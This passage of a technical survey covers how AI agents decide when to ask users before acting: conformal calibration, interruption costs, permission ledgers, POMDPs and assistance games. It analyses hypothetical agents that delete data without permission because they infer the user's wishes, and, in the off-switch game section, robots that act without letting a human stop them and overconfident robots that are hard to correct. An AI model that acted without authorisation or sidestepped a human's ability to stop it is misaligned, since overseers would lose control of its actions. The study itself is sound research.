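The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because KnowNo checks them against N scenarios for which the right option is known. For each scenario, it subtracts the model's score for the right option from 1, so a high result means that the model was far off. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as q̂. Here ε is the error rate the user will accept. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.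 If only one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

With 400 examples and an accepted error rate of 15 per cent, q̂ is the 341st result in the sorted list. If that result were 0.88, the system would keep every option with a score of at least 0.12. An agent that scored the two databases 0.8 and 0.2 would keep both options and ask, while one that scored them 0.9 and 0.1 would keep only the first and delete that database.

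If a new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, the set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − ε. If the user answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step, the robot fails only when the right option is missing from the set. Ren and colleagues made the rule slightly stricter so that the guarantee would hold with 99 per cent probability for the particular examples they had collected. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each by its lowest-confidence step, because a robot's early actions change the situations it meets later.

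In one experiment, a robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75 per cent. It succeeded in 74 per cent of 50 trials and asked for help at 58 per cent of steps. A simpler method, which adds up the model's probabilities until they reach a set total, needed help at 72 per cent of steps to plan equally well. Without help, the robot succeeded 38 per cent of the time. But KnowNo asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of trials, so it would rarely have suited users who didn't want to be interrupted.

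KnowNo's main advantage over the threshold 1 − c/L is that it doesn't depend on the model's confidence being accurate. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the options labelled D and E regardless of the right answer, the plans were still correct 87 per cent of the time, against a target of 85. The robot compensated for the worse model by asking in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67. A threshold computed from GPT-3.5's raw probabilities would not have protected against the model's bias in this way.

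But the guarantee limits how often the robot is wrong, not how much the user loses. Suppose an agent handles 100 requests, and a mistake would lose the user 5 on 90 of them and 1,000 on the other ten. An error rate of 5 per cent allows five mistakes. The user loses 25 if all five fall on the minor requests and 5,000 if they all fall on the serious ones, yet the guarantee holds in both cases. Choosing an error rate implicitly sets a ratio of c to L when all the tasks have equal stakes, but no single rate gives the right ratios when the stakes differ.

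Later work takes some account of the stakes. *CORA* (2026) keeps the rate of harmful actions by an agent operating a phone within a budget that the user sets. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives each kind of field in a tool call its own threshold and risk budget. In the database example, the name of the database to delete could have a much smaller budget than the wording of the log entry. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) first meets the risk limit and then considers the demand on human attention, on the grounds that sending every case to a person would be safe but useless.

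Other successors try to reduce unnecessary questions or to calibrate on something closer to the real outcome. *Introspective Planning* (2024) improves the model's reasoning before calibration and reports fewer unnecessary questions while keeping the guarantee, though it notes that conformal prediction still performs well below direct prediction. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) penalises the model for leaving any suitable option out of the set, so that a robot asks about an unstated preference instead of guessing. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses the threshold for requesting help by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed. This matters because better calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration over the whole task, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

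In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) recommend calibrated probabilities for a decision maker that maximises expected utility, and a set of possible outcomes for one that maximises its *value at risk*, the highest utility it can count on with a chosen probability such as 95 per cent. The second decision maker compares actions by their worst result within the set and picks the action whose worst result is best.

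If the agent must choose between deleting and archiving and cannot ask, a 95 per cent requirement puts both interpretations in the set, because "delete" alone covers only 90 per cent. The worst case is a loss of 100 for deleting and 5 for archiving, so the agent archives. With an 85 per cent requirement, "delete" is enough by itself, so the agent deletes and ignores the remaining 10 per cent. An agent that is "risk-averse" in this sense would therefore accept a one-in-ten chance of a loss of a million. Maximising expected utility would mean archiving in both cases.

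### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula already seems to address the objection that averages have no place in decisions about irreversible harm, and that an agent should instead follow a fixed rule, such as never deleting the only copy of something without asking. If the loss from an error is a million and the loss from asking is 2, the agent should ask unless its chance of error is below two in a million, which in practice means always.

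An agent may believe its chance of error is that low, but there is hardly any way to check. Under the calibration formula in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, certifying a rate of two in a million would take 499,999 examples without a violation. Even a limit of 1 per cent takes 99. The paper pools high-risk fields when they can't be certified separately, which gives it more examples but mixes different kinds of risk.

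Overconfidence matters at much lower stakes too. Suppose a mistake loses 1,000, asking a question loses 2, and the agent's stated confidence is 99.9 per cent. Its expected loss from acting is 1, so it acts without asking. But if agents with that stated confidence are right only 97 per cent of the time, the true expected loss is 30. A rule of always asking loses 2 in either case, assuming the user answers correctly. The rule is better on average if the chance that the agent is this overconfident is more than about 3.4 per cent. So a designer who cares only about expected losses can still have good reason to adopt a fixed rule, because the rule doesn't depend on the agent's stated confidence, which is likely to be wrong.

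Tang and colleagues propose a limit that the agent applies before comparing utilities. The designer chooses what counts as a severe loss and the highest acceptable probability of causing one, and the agent may consider only actions within that limit. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, an agent that sees a 1 per cent chance that a deletion would destroy irreplaceable data can't go ahead, however useful the deletion would be. But the probability comes from the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that is overconfident about an action's safety can pass the test when it shouldn't. The limit also applies to each action separately, so an agent that took 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of severe loss, would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one.

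A rule about the type of action, such as "no deletion without a backup", avoids both problems because the agent doesn't have to estimate anything. It is also harder to manipulate. Hossain and colleagues keep their safety limit outside the part of the agent that learns a user's preferences, and nothing in the agent's memory can change it. Most attacks that planted false preferences in memory still didn't lead to harmful output, which they credit to this separation.

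The drawback of fixed rules is that they also apply to harmless actions. A rule against deletion will stop the agent from clearing out an empty test database, and a developer who has to confirm fifty such deletions may stop reading the confirmations. The developer's answers then become less reliable, even for deletions that would do serious harm. Fixed rules seem most defensible for a short list of actions that are both very harmful if wrong and impossible to reverse. For everything else, the value-of-information calculation seems better, because asking too often has a real downside.

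### Knowing what the user wants is not permission

Another objection concerns an agent that has no doubts. Suppose a developer has complained for weeks about an old database, and the agent is certain that the developer wants it deleted, though nobody has told the agent to delete anything. Asking what the developer wants has no value of information because the agent already knows the answer, so under the rule it should apparently go ahead. Most people would think it should get the developer's approval first.

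Tang and colleagues handle this by recording the agent's permissions separately from its beliefs. The agent keeps a ledger of what it may do, to which objects, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified event, such as the user giving or withdrawing consent, can change the ledger. Evidence that the user would agree changes the agent's beliefs but doesn't count as agreement. An agent without permission to act may still ask for it.

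Asking can then be worthwhile even when the agent learns nothing about what the user wants. Suppose leaving the database in place loses 20, and the developer has a 99 per cent chance of approving the deletion. The agent can delete the database only with approval, and deleting it then loses nothing. The request is worth 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, or 17.8 after subtracting the loss of 2 from asking. The expected value of perfect information about the developer's intent is still zero. The earlier result that no question can be worth more than this value applies only to questions that leave the available actions unchanged, so a designer who used it to discard pointless questions would discard this one by mistake.

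Tang and colleagues reject adding a penalty for every unauthorised action to the calculation, because the agent would still act without permission whenever the benefit was large enough. Such a penalty would make the agent ask before deleting the database. If a penalty of, say, 50 applied only when the user would have refused, it would come to 0.5 on average, and the agent would delete the database without asking. In an emergency, such as a program running up huge bills overnight while the developer is asleep, the developer might want the agent to act without permission. The team can largely address this by granting permission in advance.

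Advance permission also reduces the number of confirmations. If the ledger records that the agent may delete staging databases more than a year old until the end of December, the agent doesn't have to seek approval for each one. In the original example, the agent had permission to delete either database, so only the developer's meaning was in doubt. The problem is harder when the agent's only permission is the request itself. "Delete the old staging database" presumably authorises deleting only the database the developer had in mind. If the agent is 99 per cent sure which one that is, it is also only 99 per cent sure that it has permission, and a strict requirement for verified consent would make it ask about even the smallest ambiguity. Teams that want to avoid this have to grant permission for a class of actions and have the agent use the stakes to decide which of them to ask about.

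## What does it cost to interrupt the user?

The examples so far have treated each question as a loss of about 2 minutes of the developer's time, without explaining the number. Part of that loss is the effort of reading and answering the question. The developer then has to get back into whatever they were doing, and the agent's task may stand still until the answer arrives. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a benchmark of long tasks with key details removed, also count users' loss of confidence in an agent that asks too much.

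### From seconds to dollars

Suppose the developer's time is worth $60 an hour, or $1 a minute. Reading and answering the question takes 45 seconds, which costs $0.75. The question also has a 30 per cent chance of breaking the developer's concentration, which takes five minutes to regain. That adds 0.3 × 5 × $1 = $1.50, so c is about $2.25.

Two-thirds of this comes from broken concentration, which is the hardest part to estimate. If the developer is tracing a difficult bug, the chance of breaking their concentration might be 80 per cent and the recovery time 15 minutes, which raises c to $12.75. An agent that is 90 per cent sure which database to delete has an expected loss of 10 minutes, or $10, if it acts without asking. It should therefore ask if the interruption costs $2.25, but not if it costs $12.75.

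Neither figure includes the cost of waiting for the user's answer. An hour's delay costs nothing if nobody needs the database gone until tomorrow, or if the agent has other work to do. If the delay holds up a release and each hour costs the team $20, the wait outweighs everything else in the calculation.

Lost trust is harder to estimate in dollars because it lowers the value of later questions, which a calculation that treats each question separately will miss. If the developer starts skimming after ten trivial questions, and the share of right answers falls from 95 to 90 per cent, the value of the next answer in the database example falls from $5 to nothing.

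### What interruptions do to people

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager answering emails. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes with a question, either about personnel or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

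People finished faster when someone kept interrupting them, not counting the time spent on the interruptions. They took 20.3 minutes with personnel questions and 20.6 with unrelated ones, compared with 22.8 without interruptions. They made no more errors, though they wrote slightly shorter emails. But their average stress rating on a 20-point scale rose from 6.9 to 9.5 with personnel questions and 9.1 with unrelated ones. Frustration and effort rose too.

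If we counted only time, we would conclude that interruptions saved these people more than two minutes of work. Mark and colleagues think that people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose, and that this made them more stressed. They could not tell whether people could keep this up for longer than a session of about 20 minutes. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress*, a working paper from 2010, reports the opposite pattern in its title, so whether interruptions add time or stress may well depend on the task.

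The personnel questions were no less disruptive than the unrelated ones by most of these measures. An agent's designer therefore shouldn't assume that a question causes little disruption just because it concerns the developer's current project.

The timing of an interruption seems to matter. In *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004), 25 people watched recordings of computer tasks and marked where one step ended and the next began. Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web, while full-screen pop-ups asked them to choose a headline for a news story. The pop-ups came at moments predicted to be good, such as just after the student had finished a correction, at moments predicted to be bad, such as in the middle of typing, or at random.

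Annoyance was 56 per cent higher when interruptions came at bad moments than at good ones, and frustration was 49 per cent higher. The paper's introduction instead describes the 56 per cent as a reduction from bad moments to good ones, which would be a larger difference. The students also rated the software more respectful of their work when it interrupted at a good moment. Good moments were significantly better than random ones only on time pressure, which is not surprising with 16 people.

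Adamczyk and Bailey found no significant effect on how long people took to return to their main task, although they timed this only to the nearest second. Neither experiment supports the five minutes of recovery assumed in the dollar calculation. Both used short, simple tasks with little to lose track of, so a developer in the middle of a hard problem could easily take longer to recover. The two experiments show more clearly that people dislike interruptions even when they lose no measurable time.

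### The price of waiting for a better moment

An agent can hold its question until the developer finishes a step. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) studied this approach for incoming messages in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*. They called it *bounded deferral*, in which the software may delay a message only up to a set limit. Delaying an agent's question has a further drawback, because the agent may keep working from a wrong assumption while it waits.

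In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They removed information from tasks and supplied it at fixed points during the agent's work. In one set of tool-use tasks, agents that received the missing goal after a tenth of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts 78 per cent of the time. This fell to 50 per cent when they received it after three-tenths of the work, and was 40 per cent when they never received it. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, was less useful at first but lost its value more slowly. Some of these results come from very few tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

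If the agent doesn't know what the developer wants to achieve, it should usually ask straight away, even at an awkward moment, or pause the work that depends on the answer. It can wait longer to ask about a file name.

### Predicting the cost for one person

Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, tried to estimate the cost of an interruption from what a person was doing. They filmed people at work in their offices, then had them watch the video and rate the cost of an interruption during each stretch as low, medium or high. Participants could also say how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption at each level. They then trained a statistical model to predict the level from computer activity, calendar entries, sound and gaze direction.

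The expected cost of an interruption of type D, given the evidence E, is

ECI = Σ_j p(level j | E) × u(D, level j)

where u is the amount the person would pay to avoid D at that level. With made-up values of $0.50, $3 and $10 for the three levels, and probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the expected cost is $3.15.

The model predicted the right level 73 and 64 per cent of the time for two people, each filmed for five hours. Always guessing each person's most common level would have been right 53 and 37 per cent of the time. The model's scores are probably inflated, because Horvitz and Apacible cut the recordings into two-second pieces and chose the test pieces at random, so most were next to nearly identical pieces in the training data.

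A model trained on one person and tested on the other was less accurate than always guessing the second person's most common level. Training on pooled data from three people brought accuracy back up to 55 and 66 per cent, but those three included the people the model was tested on. A designer who sets one cost of asking for all users will therefore probably be wrong about many of them.

All of these studies predate language-model agents, and direct measurements of people using such agents seem limited. Tang and colleagues compare 13 datasets and studies of agents that can offer help unprompted, and 11 of them include no outcomes for human users. One exception is ProMemAssist, a system for smart glasses that times its help based on an estimate of the wearer's mental load. Twelve people tried it for about an hour. The other exception, SCALA, covers 1,508 students over a semester but doesn't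 compare policies.

### Cost functions for agents

The simplest cost function charges a fixed amount per question, so it gives the agent no reason to group its questions, even though grouping them is easier on the developer. In the dollar example, three separate interruptions cost 3 × $2.25 = $6.75. Three questions in one message take three times as long to answer as one question but break the developer's concentration at most once, so they cost 3 × $0.75 + $1.50 = $3.75.

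A penalty that grows with the length of the message better reflects the effort of reading it, but not the effort of answering. "Why do you need this deleted?" is six words long and may take a paragraph to answer, while a long message that ends in a choice between A and B can be answered with one letter. Even a penalty that includes the effort of writing the answer can miss the work of finding it, since the developer may have to search through old emails before typing "B".

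A designer can also increase the penalty for each further question, for example 2 for the first, 3 for the second and 4.5 for the third. This roughly represents the user's fading patience, but it penalises the third question equally whether the task has three gaps or the agent has forgotten an earlier answer. An extra penalty on redundant questions alone seems fairer. An agent that calculates the value of information correctly wouldn't need it, because asking again has no value unless the first answer was unreliable. The extra penalty is useful mainly for agents that calculate this value badly or not at all.

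Users can set the interruption cost themselves, as in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, or tell the agent that they are busy, as in some experiments. This accounts for differences between people, but a setting chosen on a quiet day may be wrong when a deadline is near. A mistake may also hurt someone other than the user. A developer who hates interruptions could set a high cost, and the rest of the team would have to deal with the consequences if the agent deleted a database without asking.

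None of these functions covers privacy unless someone adds it. An airline's agent might ask a customer why they want a later flight, and the reason might be a hospital appointment. The exchange takes seconds, so a cost based on time or length would be tiny. The privacy loss depends on the answer, so the agent has to average over the answers it expects. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the customer would pay $30 to keep the reason private, that adds $3 to the expected cost of the question. Searching the customer's emails for the reason would avoid the interruption but could be a worse intrusion.

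Tang and colleagues use separately weighted terms for interruption, questioning, faulty actions and privacy. This makes omissions easier to see, but someone still has to choose the weights.

### Putting annoyance and mistakes in one unit

The threshold 1 − c/L means nothing if c is an amount of annoyance and L is a number of lost files.

One solution is to ask users what they would pay to avoid an interruption, a question Horvitz and Apacible reported that people were comfortable answering. *Bayesphone* (2005) had users put a dollar value on the disruption of a ringing phone at times of low, medium and high cost, and mark which calendar entries belonged to each level. Such amounts also reflect how much money a person has. That matters little when an agent serves one user, but an agent that serves several should not interrupt a student more often than a lawyer just because the student has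 less money.

Another approach is to infer the rate from behaviour. If a developer switches off a confirmation that would have caught a 1 per cent chance of losing an hour's work, the confirmation saved 0.6 minutes on average, and the developer apparently found the annoyance worse than that. But the developer may not have known about the risk. *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, combined the two approaches. It occasionally interrupted users to ask how interruptible they were, then learned to predict the cost of interrupting them from their activity, meetings and location.

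A developer can also limit the number of questions instead of setting how many minutes an answer must save to justify an interruption. Suppose the agent may ask three questions a day and has five, whose answers would save 40, 12, 9, 6 and 1 minutes. Asking the best three is the same as asking only those that save more than a threshold set anywhere between 6 and 9 minutes. People may find a daily limit easier to choose than a threshold, but the agent doesn't know at the start of the day which questions will come up, and a day of dangerous tasks may need more than three.

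### Learning the probabilities and varying the costs

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a gate that decides when an assistant should offer help nobody has requested. An unwanted offer, or false alarm, costs C_FA, and failing to give help that the user needed and would have accepted costs C_FN. The expected loss from offering is (1 − p_accept) × C_FA, and the expected loss from staying silent is p_need × p_accept × C_FN. The assistant should therefore offer help when

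p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm and the user has a 90 per cent chance of needing help, the assistant should offer it when the chance of acceptance is at least 27 per cent. If the chance of need is only 10 per cent, this threshold rises to 77 per cent.

Fu and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate both probabilities, using 1,800 examples prepared with a larger model. When the estimated chance of acceptance was within 0.1 of the threshold, as it was in about 11 per cent of cases, the small model reasoned longer before deciding.

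In a test on records of people coding, writing and going about daily life, 22.9 per cent of PRISM's offers were false alarms, compared with 50.2 per cent for an earlier system. Much of that difference probably comes from the underlying model, whose false-alarm rate was already 26.7 per cent before training. Training more clearly reduced misses, with the trained system offering help in 98.9 per cent of the cases that called for it, up from 73.8 per cent. Other language models judged which offers were welcome, and they agreed with human volunteers on 89.1 per cent of a sample.

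The formula made results worse when the probabilities were poor. With the untrained model, the cost-based threshold scored 70.3 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, compared with 80.7 for a fixed cut-off of 0.5. In another test, the gate was set to treat help as always needed and to use only the probability that the user would accept it, and false alarms rose to 62.5 per cent. Fu and colleagues explain that people often accept useful suggestions even when they come at a bad time. By the same reasoning, a user who answers every question may still mind being asked.

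PRISM learns the probabilities, but the designer sets both costs by hand. Only their ratio affects the threshold, so the designer has to choose just one number, the disputed exchange rate. Fu and colleagues partly avoid this choice by varying the cost of a miss and summarising the benefits and false alarms across all the settings in a single score. The full curve would be more useful to an individual user than the score, because a system that does better over the whole range may do worse at that user's ratio.

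Pu and colleagues avoid the exchange rate by dividing the improvement in task success by the number of questions. The ratio shows which agents ask efficiently, but an agent can't use it to decide when to stop asking. An agent that asks only its single most useful question may get the highest ratio, even if its next question would also have been worth asking. Pu and colleagues leave combining benefit and cost to future work.

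For a single decision, the agent often doesn't need to know the exact cost of an interruption. In the database example, a reliable answer is worth $10, so the agent should ask its question even if interrupting the developer costs $5 instead of $1. It needs a more precise estimate only if the plausible range of costs includes $10.

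## How is the choice modelled over a whole conversation?

The calculation so far assumes that the agent acts straight after the answer. In a conversation it can also ask a follow-up question, or do other work first and ask later, and both options change the value of asking now. The usual model for such a series of decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Partially observable" means that the agent can't see everything that matters, in this case the user's intent. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

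### The parts of the model

| Part of a POMDP | In a conversation with a user |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | The user's intent θ |
| Visible state | The files, databases and messages the agent can read |
| Actions | Questions q, and task actions a such as deleting a database |
| Observations | Answers y, which arrive with probability p(y \| q, θ) |
| Transitions | A question leaves the intent unchanged, and a task action ends the conversation |
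| Rewards | −c for each question, and U(θ, a) for the task action |
| Starting belief | The probability of each intent after the user's request |

After each answer y, the agent updates its belief from b to b_y by Bayes' rule, as it did for a single question, and the new belief serves as the starting point for the next one. V(b) is still the value of acting now. Let V*(b) be the value of playing the rest of the conversation as well as possible, including any further questions. Then

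V*(b) = max { V(b), max_q [ −c + Σ_y p(y | q, b) V*(b_y) ] }

This is the Bellman equation for the problem. It compares taking the best action now with asking the best question and choosing optimally afterwards. V* appears on both sides because the agent faces the same choice again after every answer. One can solve the equation by working backwards from an agent with no questions left, which gets V(b). That gives the value of having one question left, which gives the value of having two, and so on. One-step lookahead stops at one question left, so it uses V(b_y) where the full equation has V*(b_y).

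In the database example, when the developer's answers were right 95 per cent of the time, asking once and then acting lost 7 on average, including 2 for the question. But an answer of "B" left the agent only 67.9 per cent sure of B, so it would do better to ask again before acting. If it asks a second time whenever the first answer is "B", and a wrong first answer doesn't make a wrong second answer more likely, the average loss falls to about 3.5, including the loss from the extra question. One-step lookahead therefore undervalues the first question, because it leaves out the agent's option to follow up a surprising answer.

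Tang and colleagues include the user's workload and long-term relationship with the agent in the state, along with the intent, so asking can change the state as well as reveal it. The Bellman equation can then assign a lower value to asking a trivial question because doing so makes the developer's later answers less reliable. They also add a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards more the further away they are. They point out that the factor means little without knowing how much real time a step takes. A factor of 0.9 makes an agent very impatient if each step is a second, but fairly patient if each step is a day.

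### When neither question is worth asking alone

Suppose the developer wants the agent to merge a file of customer orders with a file of supplier orders. Dates in each file may put either the day or the month first, so "03/04" could mean 3 April or 4 March. No day in either file is later than the 12th, so the agent can't infer the formats from the data. It should join the files as they are if the formats match, and otherwise swap the day and month in the supplier file first. Each file is equally likely to use either format, independently of the other. A wrong merge carries a loss of 100, and each question a loss of 10.

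| Plan | Cost of questions | Expected loss from a wrong merge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Ask about one file, then merge | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Ask about both files, then merge | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If the agent learns that the customer file puts the day first, the supplier file is still equally likely to use either date order, so merging is still as likely to be wrong as right. The answer is therefore worth 0, as is the answer to a question about the supplier file. An agent using one-step lookahead calculates a net value of −10 for every question, so it merges the files without asking and loses 50 on average.

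The Bellman equation gives the right plan, which is to ask about both files. Once the agent knows one format, a question about the other removes an expected loss of 50 for a cost of 10. The value after the first answer is therefore −10 instead of −50, and the value of asking the first question is −10 − 10 = −20. This is better than the −50 from merging now, and asking about both files remains better for any cost below 25 per question.

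An agent can notice that it is in this situation without solving the whole POMDP. No question or series of questions can be worth more than the expected value of perfect information, which is 50 here. When that value is high but no single question on the agent's list scores well, the agent has reason to look further ahead. It can also score both questions as one message, which is worth 50 and costs at most 20, or think of a better question. Asking whether the two files write dates the same way, for example, is worth 50 and costs 10. One-step lookahead would choose that question if it were on the list, so the failure is partly due to not coming up with good questions.

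Choosing questions by information gain would also work here, since each question about a format provides one bit of information. But the agent would still ask the same two questions if a wrong merge lost only 1. Ask2Decide, a test of whether agents ask about the right facts, also includes facts whose value depends on other facts.

If an agent's inputs are accurate and its only alternative to asking is to act and finish, one-step lookahead can make it stop asking too soon, but can't make it ask when it should have acted at once. V*(b_y) is never lower than V(b_y), because an agent that may ask more questions can always decline to. So if asking a question is better than acting now even without follow-ups, it is also better when follow-ups are allowed.

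### Waiting for more information

Agents often have another alternative, which is to do some other part of the job first. This adds a third option to the Bellman equation:

−w + Σ_o p(o | b) V*(b_o)

Here w is the loss from waiting and o is whatever the agent observes in the meantime.

Suppose the agent must also write an inventory of the server, and has a 60 per cent chance of finding a note while doing so that shows which database the developer means. If the developer's answers are always right, asking now costs 2. Writing the inventory first and asking only if no note turns up costs 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average. So the agent should postpone the question, even though asking now has a net value of 8 compared with deleting a database now. An agent using one-step lookahead would ask too early because its calculation leaves out the inventory.

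Postponing the question saves 1.2 here, so it is worthwhile only if waiting loses less than that. If the inventory itself depended on which database the developer meant, a 10 per cent chance of wasting 30 minutes would lose 3 on average. Agents don't seem to judge this well yet. When Gulati and colleagues let models decide for themselves when to ask, only two asked at all. On average, they asked 43 and 50 per cent of the way through the task, which is late if the missing information is the goal.

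### Spoken dialogue systems

Researchers first applied these ideas to spoken conversations with software. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, explains that POMDPs seemed a natural fit because speech recognition made frequent errors. The system couldn't reliably detect these errors, so it could never be certain what the user had said.

Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, described Quartet, which they used in a prototype receptionist for Microsoft's offices. Quartet kept separate probabilities for whether the user was paying attention, whether it had heard the words correctly, what the user wanted, and whether the two were engaged in the same activity. In one exchange, a visitor asked it to contact Fred Smith, and the speech recogniser returned "I am here to visit Fred Smith way you contact in". The system still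 assigned a high enough probability to the visitor's goal to offer to call him. If the probability had been lower, it could have asked the visitor to repeat the request or to confirm one particular guess.

Paek and Horvitz acknowledged that calculating the exact value of information requires considering every possible sequence of observations. Quartet considered only the next observation, and they cited earlier work that had found this a reasonable approximation. The two date formats show how the approximation can fail, but a receptionist's questions probably depend less on each other, since knowing whom someone has come to visit is useful by itself.

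Williams and Young set out a full POMDP treatment of spoken dialogue in 2007. In his case study, Williams reports that experiments with "toy" dialogue systems confirmed the method's benefits, but that applying it directly to larger systems proved difficult. The number of possibilities multiplies with each added detail or turn. If a tourist's request has five details with ten possible values each, the system must track 100,000 possible intents. If it can ask 20 questions with three possible answers each, one turn can go 60 ways, and five turns can go about 778 million ways.

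*The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, by Young, Schatzmann and colleagues, reduced both numbers. Their tourist information system grouped intents together so it didn't have to track each one separately. For example, it could treat all hotels as one group until the user said something that distinguished cheap ones from expensive ones. It also planned using a short summary of its belief, then translated the result into a specific thing to say. Such shortcuts were still necessary in 2013, when Young, Gašić and colleagues described exact representation and optimisation as computationally intractable in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*.

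*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) combines this kind of planning with a language model. The planner assigns a probability to each candidate goal and scores possible next steps by their long-term effect. The language model then puts the chosen step into words. The number of possible conversations still grows just as fast with each turn.

### A reward that only the user knows

A POMDP treats the user as a source of answers, but users also choose what to say and usually want the agent to succeed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, now commonly called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, their actions a_H and a_R, and the human's intent θ. Only the human knows θ, so the robot gains by learning about it and the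 human gains by teaching the robot. The model therefore needs no separate reward for asking or explaining.

Their example shows that the best choice for someone working alone can be a poor way to communicate. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples. But if the robot assumes that people behave as they would alone, and initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it will conclude from two staples that θ is probably well below a half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. The human can instead make one of each, which is worth 0.02 less but can signal that the robot should make 50 of each, worth 50.

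Users of language-model agents face a similar choice when they decide how much to write. A developer who knows there are two candidate databases might add a date to the request, and an agent that expects this can learn something when the date is missing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies can be found by solving a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator, who tells the robot what to do and tells the human what to do for each possible intent. The robot then needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. This POMDP is hard to solve because the number of instructions the coordinator could give grows exponentially with the number of intents. With three possible messages and ten possible intents, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to assign a message to each intent. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*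 (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor and still finds the optimal solution, by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Its method also works for humans who aren't perfectly rational.

A simpler approach is to fix a model of the user in advance. A rule for how a user with each intent would respond gives the agent p(y | q, θ), so the user becomes part of the environment and the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP with one decision maker. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use this reduction in their system, REVOIR, which builds on assistance games. The resulting strategy is optimal only for users who behave like the model. For example, if the model assumes that developers always correct a wrong guess, the agent will guess freely and may delete the wrong database while the developer is away from the keyboard.

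### The value of deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same framework to analyse when a robot should let a human stop it. The robot has a proposed action with utility U for the human. It can act without letting the human intervene, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. For an AI agent, announcing the action and waiting is the same as asking "Shall I go ahead?"

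A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without the human, the robot must choose between acting and switching off based on its belief, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose an agent is considering a clean-up script that has a 70 per cent chance of gaining the developer 10 and a 30 per cent chance of losing them 40. Running it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, so an agent that couldn't ask should do nothing, which is worth 0. If the agent asks, the developer allows the script in the 70 per cent of cases where it helps, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The value of deferring is therefore 7 − 0 = 7.

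This is again the expected value of perfect information, for a choice between acting and not acting. Like the value of any free information, it can't be negative. The robot will leave the off switch alone, even without being built to obey, if it aims for what the human wants, is unsure what that is, and expects the human to choose well.

The last condition matters because humans make mistakes. If the developer gives the wrong answer with probability ε whether or not the script is good, asking is worth 0.7 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.3 × ε × 40 = 7 − 19ε. At an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 5.1. Above about 37 per cent it is negative, and the agent should do nothing without asking. The surer the agent is, the fewer mistakes it takes:

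| Probability that the script helps | Value of deferring to a perfect user | Error rate at which deferring stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 37% |
| 90% | 4 | 31% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 3.9% |

In the 90 and 99 per cent cases, an agent that doesn't defer runs the script. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows where to go and the toddler doesn't know when to stop it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For an agent that is completely certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human never errs.

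People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a formula in which the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. With β = 10, the developer would wrongly refuse a helpful script 27 per cent of the time but allow a harmful one only 2 per cent of the time, and deferring would still be worth 4.9 in the original example. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions that errors follow this formula and that the robot's belief is a bell curve, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

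An overconfident robot is hard to correct. A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this lowers the value of its work, which is highest when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

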